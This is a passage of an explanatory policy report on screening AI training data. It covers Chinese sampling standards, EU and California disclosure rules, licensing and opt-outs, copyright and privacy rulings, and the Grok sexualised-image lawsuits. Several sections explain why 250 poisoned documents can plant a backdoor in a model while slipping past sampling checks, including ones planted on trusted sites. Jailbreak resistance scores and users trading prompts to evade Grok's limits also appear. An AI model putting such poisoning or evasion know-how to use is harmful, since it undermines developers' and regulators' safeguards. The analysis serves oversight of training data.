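The reference appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the group on socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Such a list could also remove harmless pages, as C4's blocklist did. The appendix partly addresses this by calling for tests of the finished model on questions it *should* answer, about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer. A model could pass both tests by learning when to refuse, regardless of what knowledge it gained from its training data.

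### What the pass marks measure

The appendix recommends two checks of a provider's filtering for each type of data, such as text or images. In the first, people examine at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. In the second, software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. The appendix doesn't explain why the software check has a higher pass mark, but the drafters may have expected software to miss some problems that a person would notice.

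A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate how common a fault is. If exactly 4% of the items are bad, the typical sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{4{,}000}}\approx0.3\%$$

A dataset with 3% bad items would almost always pass, and one with 5% would fail about 998 times in 1,000. A developer that did not filter a dataset with many bad items would therefore be very unlikely to pass by chance.

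The check for personal information is much tougher. An assessor again draws at least 4,000 items, but here every item containing personal information needs consent or another legal basis. If just one item in 1,000 lacked both, a dataset would have only about a 2% chance of passing:

$$(1-0.001)^{4{,}000}\approx1.8\%$$

Data from the open web could hardly meet this standard unless assessors readily accepted other legal grounds. CSET considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

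### Looking for 250 documents

The pass marks tolerate a lot of bad material, and they work least well against poison. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If an average document in such a dataset has 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. The chance that a manual check of 4,000 documents includes even one is

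$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{260{,}000{,}000}\right)^{4{,}000}\approx0.4\%$$

Reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. At a minute each, that would take about 52,000 hours, or roughly 26 people working for a year. They would also have to realise that an odd phrase followed by nonsense was an attack rather than a broken web page.

The software check would examine 26 million documents, including about 25 of the poisoned ones. However, keywords about separatism or pornography won't match gibberish or the technical notes that Hu and colleagues used to poison agents.

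Even if the software flagged all 25 poisoned documents and nothing else, the dataset would still pass, because a 98% pass mark allows 520,000 bad documents in a sample of 26 million. The test measures how common bad material is, but extremely rare material can create a backdoor. A test for poison would need to prompt an investigation after a single confirmed find.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the models' training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form for this summary. Providers fill in the approximate amount of each type of data, the main public datasets, the names of crawlers, and whether they trained on users'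 data or on text from other models. In a field near the end, they describe in general terms the measures they took to remove illegal content.

A provider can fill in that field without giving any numbers, such as how many files it scanned, what threshold it used or how many flags turned out to be correct. Amazon's letter to Senator Grassley gave far more detail than the EU form requires.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. According to the Act's preamble, the summaries should be broad in scope instead of technically detailed, and should mainly help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Even for that purpose, parts of the form are unclear. The form requires the top 10% of crawled domain names, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that this could mean 10% for each type of content or 10% overall.

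Regulators can learn more than the public because the Act also requires most providers to prepare technical documentation that covers how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. Providers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. For models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, the Code lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure, alongside others such as monitoring what users ask and training a model to refuse. A developer can follow the Code without filtering weapons research from its data if its other measures are good enough. This is quite sensible, given how easily a filtered open-weight model can relearn a subject, but it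 means that the EU has no equivalent of China's 5% limit.

### From four summaries to eighty

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models, although the AI Office could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of the training data, much as they had for earlier models.

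Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for public summaries using search engines, chatbots, model pages and technical reports. By 20 January 2026 they had found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though Microsoft hadn't labelled it as a public summary. Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft still had more than a year to produce one.

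Blankvoort and colleagues graded these documents with 242 small tests, such as whether a summary gives a contact address or names the crawler. One person scored each test 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight for important questions, and a second person checked the scores. The Swiss summary, for a family of models called Apertus, scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Its only answer to one question about the data was an assurance that Microsoft follows the relevant laws.

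Most large companies waited until enforcement was close. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. They were still hard to find, and the lab came across some of the pages almost by accident. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80. All six companies missing in January have published at least one. Part of the increase comes from Microsoft's summaries for a series of older models.

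The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one that the lab could find, including Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That number is uncertain because closely related models can sometimes share a summary. For example, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the lab doesn't know whether Sol is different enough to need its own.

The lab grades summaries from A+ to F. These are its grades for one model from each of several providers:

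| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Small and open projects get most of the best grades. They have fewer trade secrets to protect, and some train largely on datasets that are already public. Bria AI also scored well in January because it trains only on licensed pictures, and the form has few questions about those.

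Chinese companies were slower than American ones to publish summaries. In early August the lab had found only MiniMax's, but it has since found others from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. DeepSeek, which helped draft the Chinese standard, has the lowest transparency grade in the table.

### What the summaries reveal about illegal content

The lab grades what a provider has written and can't compare it with the data, so a good grade doesn't mean that a model's data is clean. The grades are especially uninformative about illegal content. In January, only 17 of the 242 tests covered the form's section on data processing, which deals with copyright opt-outs as well as illegal material.

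AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment of OpenAI's summary for an earlier model, shows how little a vague answer can lower a transparency score. The lab criticised OpenAI for writing that its measures against illegal content "may include" certain techniques, which leaves open whether OpenAI used any of them, but still gave the data processing section 90% for transparency. It deducted far more for the summary's list of public datasets, which named only Common Crawl.

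OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, has two sentences on illegal content. It says the measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. The form asks for the most relevant domains crawled, but OpenAI lists only types of site, such as academic repositories and legal resources, without addresses. By early August, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

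The lab found similar "may" wording in a Microsoft summary. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing CSAM or describe any relevant measures. These companies may still filter their data, and OpenAI's statement to Bloomberg about scanning was more definite than anything in its summary. But someone who read only the summaries could not tell how many of its images a company scans, if any.

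### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information about a model, evaluate it and restrict its sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

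The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then. The Office assumed in its requests that companies had used the previous year to prepare their documents and either sign the Code of Practice or find another way to comply. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

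More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026).

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail, from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The questions about training data concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. Separate safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen mentioned no questions about how companies screen their data for abuse images, dangerous knowledge or poisoning.

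A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine for failing to answer. This puts pressure on companies that publish nothing, but less on those that publish a vague summary, because the Office would first have to decide that the summary isn't "sufficiently detailed".

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, this time about safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Their examples were computing use and test results, but the same problem applies to providers' statements about filtering training data.

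### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they trained on. It asks whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why, but sets no limit on what the data may contain. An illustrator might learn from a summary which datasets a company used and when it collected them. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

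xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, and xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal on 18 November 2026. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

### The case for checking anyway

None of these rules would reliably keep a backdoor or a rare illegal image out of a model, but they can still do some good. The record-keeping is probably the most useful part. A developer that kept a source and a timestamp for every item, as the Chinese standard specifies, could tell NCMEC where a flagged file came from, information that Amazon's reports lacked. If abuse images were later found in a dataset, the developer could also use these records to identify which models were trained on it.

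Records also help investigators trace subliminal learning, which they can't do by reading the data. Providers are asked on the EU form to name the models that wrote their synthetic data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so an investigator would know where to look if an odd trait appeared in both generations. The summary also mentions specialised internal and third-party models without naming them, so the public record is incomplete.

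Sampling is also worthwhile if the problem is common enough. A random sample of 4,000 images from NudeNet would have included, on average, about four of the harmful pictures of minors that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found there, and would have had a 98% chance of including at least one. A rule requiring someone to check each source before using it could have exposed the problem much sooner, though the checker would have needed legal permission to look at the images, or a partner such as the Centre.

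The Chinese and European rules would also work better if combined. China's standard requires providers to sample and filter their data but not to publish the results, and the public summary required by the EU doesn't have to include such results either. A developer could add the number of files scanned, flagged and confirmed to its EU summary without revealing trade secrets or web addresses. Amazon has already published two of those three figures.

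## Licensing review, permission and model safety

The records that let a developer trace a file can also show whether the developer had the right to use it. Developers call this check a licensing review, and lawyers rather than safety researchers usually run it. The review could still make models safer, either because permitted text is cleaner than the rest of the web or because good records make a bad source easier to remove.

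### What a reviewer checks

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on a free dataset of 50,000 medical questions and answers. The reviewer first checks the source, because the person who uploaded the dataset may have copied it from a patients' forum. The reviewer then checks the licence terms. Some licences allow only academic or non-commercial use, many require credit to the author, and "share-alike" licences require anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms.

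A contract can add further limits. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models, so the reviewer needs to know whether ChatGPT wrote the answers. Lawyers disagree about whether such terms bind someone who merely downloaded the output from a third party.

If the text came from the web, the reviewer checks whether the site has opted out of AI crawling. Site owners do this in robots.txt, a public file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore it, and adding a ban doesn't remove copies they have already saved. The reviewer has to consider privacy separately, because a licence to use the text doesn't provide a legal basis for using a patient's name. The personal documents in CommonPool show how easily such details end up in public datasets.

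Some licences are invalid because the person who granted them didn't own the work. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) call this "license laundering". They also warn that some licences cover only a collection, not the works in it. FineWeb, for example, has an open licence, but each web page in it is still under its author's copyright.

### Missing and wrong licences

In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. They gathered the licences listed on three websites, then looked for the licence each dataset's authors had given the data itself. If they found several, they applied the strictest.

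| Website | No licence listed | Label too permissive | Labelled for commercial use, but restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 519 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 462 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 351 |

The third column includes datasets that their creators had restricted but for which the website listed no licence. These account for most of GitHub's 29%. The last column counts only the more serious mistake, a label that could lead a company to break the licence. On Hugging Face, about a quarter of the datasets labelled for commercial use were restricted to non-commercial or academic use.

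Mahari and colleagues think the errors usually arose because people mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Some of the errors are debatable because the audit treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Even after the recheck, the reviewers could find no licence for about 31% of the datasets.

A dataset can pass a licensing review and still have a bad effect on a model. For example, training GPT-4.1 on bird names from an 1838 book, which has long been out of copyright, made it write as if it lived in the 19th century.

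### Models trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. It includes research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. To find suitable web pages, the team searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. They then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice might apply to only one photograph on a page.

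Two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, were trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile. Both did well on academic knowledge and code. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of similar size and training budget on more than half of the tests, but it was weaker on everyday common sense, possibly because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs and hobby pages. Qwen3 8B scored higher on most tests, but its developers had trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

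The openly licensed text still contained toxic material and personal information, so Kandpal and colleagues used classifiers to remove toxic documents and replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Their main results don't include any test of toxic output or of responses to harmful requests, so they don't show whether Comma is safer than a model trained on ordinary web text.

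The Common Pile could be safer than a general web crawl in some ways and more dangerous in others. It probably contains less abuse, but it also contains many scientific papers, the kind of source O'Brien and colleagues used to compile their list of terms about biological threats.

Kandpal and colleagues avoided datasets written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on text from a model trained on unlicensed data. Avoiding these datasets may also make a model safer by reducing the chance that it picks up hidden traits from a related model that generated its training data.

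### The Swiss model's safety scores

Apertus, the Swiss family of models whose public summary earned top marks, does have published safety results. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. In January 2025, the developers collected the robots.txt files of the largest websites, and they applied any bans in them to text crawled as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

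As with Comma, the developers cleaned the data in a separate step. They trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and discarded the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, except in some datasets that others had already filtered. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers.

The table compares the larger model with several others. The first three columns come from HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, including requests that use "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around its safety training). The last column measures how well a model recognises veiled toxicity in other people's text. Lower scores are better in every column except the last.

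| Model | Harmful requests, overall | Asked directly | With jailbreaks | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 0.2 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 0.4 | 78.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 0.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 86.2 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus and the other models they tested rarely produced toxic text. On harmful requests overall, Apertus did worse than eight of the 11 other fully open models, meaning models whose training data and weights are both public. Its weakness was jailbreaks, which the team chose not to train it to resist because anyone with the weights could undo that training. They expect companies that deploy the model to add their own safeguards.

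The 4chan experiment suggested that a model trained on less toxicity would be worse at recognising it, which might explain the low score on this task. But the smaller Apertus model scored 80.2 after similar filtering, so the filter can't be the whole explanation.

These scores can't isolate the effect of permission, because the models differ in size, data and post-training. Isolating it would require training two models in the same way, one with the unpermitted text and one without, and comparing their toxicity and responses to harmful requests. Neither the Comma nor the Apertus team reports such a test.

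### What opt-outs remove

Permission also affects which text remains available for training. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supplied three popular training datasets, including C4. Sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler accounted for about 1% of the tokens in mid-2023 and between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, their share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

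News sites drove much of the change. Full bans covered nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sources, up from 3% a year earlier. The bans also varied by developer, covering 25.9% of tokens from C4's largest sources for OpenAI's crawlers but only 4.1% for Meta's. Two developers who both obeyed robots.txt could therefore end up with quite different data.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how respecting websites' opt-outs affects model performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Those sites supplied 8% of the tokens. The model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8% on ten general tests and the other averaged 42.5%, which is no real difference. When another 1,158 news publishers were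 also removed, the average was 42.6%.

Medicine was an exception. When the researchers added text from opted-out medical sites near the end of a longer training run, the score of a model otherwise trained on permitted text rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on one set of biomedical questions. The same addition in a shorter run made no difference on that test. The models were small, and the effect of excluding these sites might be larger or smaller in a bigger model.

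News may have mattered so little because other websites repeat it. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. These made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the filtered one, a drop of only about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. A newspaper can therefore opt out and still have much of its reporting in the training data, through copies on other websites.

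### Does respecting opt-outs leave a worse mix?

A developer who respects opt-outs may be left with less reliable text if reliable publishers block crawlers more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

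To see what this could do to a dataset, suppose a share $u$ of its news text comes from misinformation sites. If a fraction $b_u$ of those sites and a fraction $b_r$ of reputable sites opt out, and all sites supply equal amounts of text, the new share is

$$\frac{u(1-b_u)}{u(1-b_u)+(1-u)(1-b_r)}$$

If $u$ is 10%, dropping every site with any such ban would double the share to about 20%. Obeying only the bans on Anthropic's ClaudeBot would raise it to about 16%.

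The argument is therefore right that misinformation becomes a larger share of the news in the dataset, but the amount of misinformation shrinks slightly, because a few misinformation sites opt out too. The main loss is reliable reporting that might have contradicted the false claims. News is a small part of most training data, though. The 1,158 publishers that Fan and colleagues removed supplied only about 4% of the tokens, and an educational filter like FineWeb-Edu's probably discards many misinformation pages.

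Fan and colleagues found some support for the worry. Their model trained only on permitted text was worse at resisting deliberately falsified facts, and they suggest that newspaper articles help with this. But removing the other news publishers as well did not reduce its score on questions about political claims. The evidence suggests a weakness in one kind of factual judgement rather than a general decline.

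Some sites also refuse to send pages to crawlers without listing the block in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by sending requests under ClaudeBot's name. About a quarter of sites in each group refused, so the groups differ less in actual access than in their robots.txt rules. The researchers didn't examine any company's training data, and a developer can buy a licence from a newspaper that blocks its crawler. Large companies can afford this more easily than university projects.

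Opt-outs may matter more when a chatbot searches the web than during its training. By May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT fetches pages for a user, while hardly any misinformation sites did. If ChatGPT follows these restrictions, it has fewer good pages to consult on obscure subjects, where propaganda already fills gaps in reliable coverage.

### What the Anthropic settlement changed

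Copyright owners can also sue, though winning may not change a model. In 2025, US judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was lawful but its piracy of books was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated books. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

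Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies made from them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment. The company may have to keep some files for legal reasons. It doesn't have to retrain, alter or withdraw any model.

Anthropic's commercial models may have contained nothing from the pirated books to remove. ABC News reports that Anthropic used the books to train Claude, but National Law Review says the company told the court that neither library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is right, the settlement concerned files that had no direct effect on the models people use; otherwise, those models still contain whatever they learned from the books.

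Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by the authors' lawyers, says that the settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training and leaves authors free to sue over what a model writes. The settlement may well make developers more careful about where they get books, but it gives them no reason to check whether a book contains anything dangerous.

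### Does a model contain copies?

A court's ruling could extend to the model itself if the law treated the weights as a copy of the training data. Two European courts considered versions of this question in November 2025 and came to different conclusions.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court inferred that the models had memorised the lyrics, and held that lyrics fixed in a model's weights count as a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights are only numbers. It ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both in the models and in their answers. By this reasoning, filtering the lyrics out of the answers would not avoid infringement, because the model would still contain a copy.

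The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it had taken place in Britain, and argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument because it found that the model's weights had never stored Getty's photographs, so the model was not a copy, however Stability had trained it. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because some generated images included its watermark.

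The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the judges applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced long passages nearly word for word. Both rulings came from courts of first instance, so higher courts may rule differently. Meanwhile, developers have good reason to prevent memorisation.

To limit memorization, the developers of Apertus used a method called Goldfish loss, which skips the training penalty for about 2% of tokens. The model is therefore not directly trained to predict some words in each passage. To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. The models recalled them no better than passages they had never been trained on, with 22 exceptions among 10,672 passages. The exceptions all came from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays.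 Many versions of these works exist online, and small differences in layout change which words the method skips.

This should reduce the risk of reproducing lyrics or private letters, but it is not meant to stop a model from learning facts. A model could explain a laboratory method without having memorised any sentence of the paper that described it.

### Models built on unlawfully processed personal data

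Data protection law can also apply to the trained model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it, through either an attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant.

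The Board says that if a developer processed training data unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the breach may also make later use of the model unlawful, depending on the case. Another company that adopts the model should make appropriate checks on how its developer built it. If the model is truly anonymous, EU data protection law doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful.

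Regulators can fine a developer, restrict its processing or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The Opinion is guidance, and national regulators decide each case, but it goes well beyond the Anthropic settlement. Like the copyright rulings, though, it depends largely on what someone can extract from the model about particular people or works. A model that can't reproduce any name from its training data could pass the anonymity test and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

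### Tracing and removing a bad source

Permission itself has little proven effect on safety, but the records a licensing review requires can be very useful. Andrews, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, describes the case as a warning to companies without strong provenance protocols. A company ordered to destroy every copy of certain files has to know where those copies are. The same knowledge helps if a supplier's data turns out to contain a backdoor or bad medical advice.

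Good records can also make retraining much cheaper. Large developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If they know when each source entered the training data, they can return to the last checkpoint before a bad source and continue without it. Apertus used translated debates from the European Parliament only in its final pretraining stage, from 13.5 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. If someone found a serious fault in those translations, the team could go back to the 13.5-trillion mark and repeat only a tenth of the pretraining:

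$$\frac{15-13.5}{15}=10\%$$

The 70-billion-parameter model's main run took about 6 million GPU hours, so this would save more than 5 million. The team would also have to repeat the post-training. Without a record of the order in which the data was used, the only safe choice would be to restart training from the beginning.

The saving disappears if the bad source was present from the beginning, as most web text was. Removing a source can leave copies elsewhere, like the republished *New York Times* articles, so a developer would need to search the rest of the data for matching text. The developer also has to suspect the source before removing it. If an attacker plants 250 documents in the comment section of a respected, fully licensed website, the records will show a trustworthy origin, and the developer will have no reason to suspect the site until tests of the model reveal a problem.

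## Released models, and rules on what they produce

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, but anyone with an account can see what the model produces. An image generator that makes something illegal may have learned from illegal pictures, but it can also combine things it learned from lawful ones. Its output also depends on which requests the company lets it carry out. In the case of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), critics have blamed the training data, the design of the product and the lack of safeguards.

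### Grok's 11 days

In December 2025, Musk announced that users of the social network X could use Grok to edit any picture posted there with one click. Use of the feature surged on 29 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates how many sexualised images Grok made from then until the end of 8 January.

The Center, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic, sexualised images of people. Scaled up to all the images, that is about 3 million, or 190 a minute. In 101 of the sampled images, the person appeared to be a child, which scales up to about 23,000. Researchers checked the images of children by hand and counted only people who were clearly under 18.

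The sample was large enough for these estimates. A count of 101 has a typical error of about 10, so the 95% range for sexualised images of children runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The sampling error for the estimate of 3 million is only about 1%.

The definition matters more, because the Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual poses. The 3 million could therefore include a swimwear advert with an invented model, and the 23,000 is not a count of CSAM. The researchers also didn't see the prompts or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not agreed to them, though one image showed Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, presumably without her consent.

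X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January.

### Training data, product design or weak safeguards

Product design has the clearest link to the surge, which came just after the launch of a new button. Nothing suggests that xAI changed the model's training data that week. The button let users start from a photograph of a real person, so Grok could produce that person's likeness even if its training data contained no pictures of them.

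The evidence on safeguards comes mostly from lawsuits. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that most large AI developers built their products to prevent sexualised images, while xAI removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode". It says Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and stated that words like "teenage" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. It also says users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits, and could still make sexualised images in a separate app and website after X announced its restrictions in January.

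The company told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports such people to the police. Both states sued under consumer protection law. Virginia argues that the companies misled people about their safeguards, and a court could agree without ruling on how xAI trained Grok.

xAI has also tried to hold users responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making CSAM with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls this the first such case, and points out that xAI was facing other suits that argued the opposite.

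The evidence on training data is the weakest. Creţu and colleagues' experiment showed that a generator can combine lawful concepts. A user can also supply material the generator lacks. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes a girl's claim that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. If the claim is true, the photograph supplied her likeness, and Grok needed only a general ability to draw bodies and edit pictures.

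The same suit names Stability AI as a defendant. It alleges that the company trained Stable Diffusion 1.0 on a dataset containing explicit material, released the model without adequate protection, and later loosened stronger protections after users complained.

An engineer at xAI could test these explanations separately, but outsiders can't. Running the same model with its filters on and off would measure the effect of the safeguards. Training a second model without the suspect pictures would measure the effect of the data, though it would be very expensive.

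### The claim that xAI trained Grok on abuse images

On 26 August 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse, identified only as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in California. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) says the suit appears to be the first publicly reported one to accuse the company of training Grok on CSAM. Doe alleges that xAI's training data included pictures of her abuse, and that Grok then produced new explicit images with her likeness. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the suit also accuses xAI of reusing Grok's abusive images as training data.

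The recycling claim relies partly on xAI's terms, which, according to the complaint, treat public posts on X and Grok's own output as training data by default. Under such terms, an abuse image posted on X could end up in the next model's training data. The terms don't prove that this happened, because xAI could have filtered such images out first. xAI's EU summary doesn't settle whether it did, because it doesn't mention removing CSAM.

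The claim about her likeness could be stronger evidence, depending on whether a user uploaded a photograph of her. If nobody did and Grok still drew a recognisable picture, the likeness probably came from the training data. If someone did, the images are very weak evidence about training. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on open problems in this area of law, suggests asking whether a developer trained a model on images of a particular person, because it is harder to prove that the developer used a particular image.

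xAI's own records would be better evidence than anything Grok draws. Jane Doe belongs to a US Justice Department programme that notifies victims, so investigators probably already have hashes of the pictures. An expert could compare these with xAI's stored training files, if the company kept them and a court ordered it to hand them over.

The claim is an allegation that no court appears to have ruled on yet, and xAI does not appear to have answered this suit publicly. In another case, the company said it had sent NCMEC more than 73,000 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. Those figures suggest that xAI monitors its users, but they don't establish what was in the training data.

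Jane Doe wants compensation, an order to stop xAI from making or possessing such material, and the destruction of what Grok has already made. Deleting those images would not change the model, as Doe argues in her complaint.

### How much abuse material analysts find

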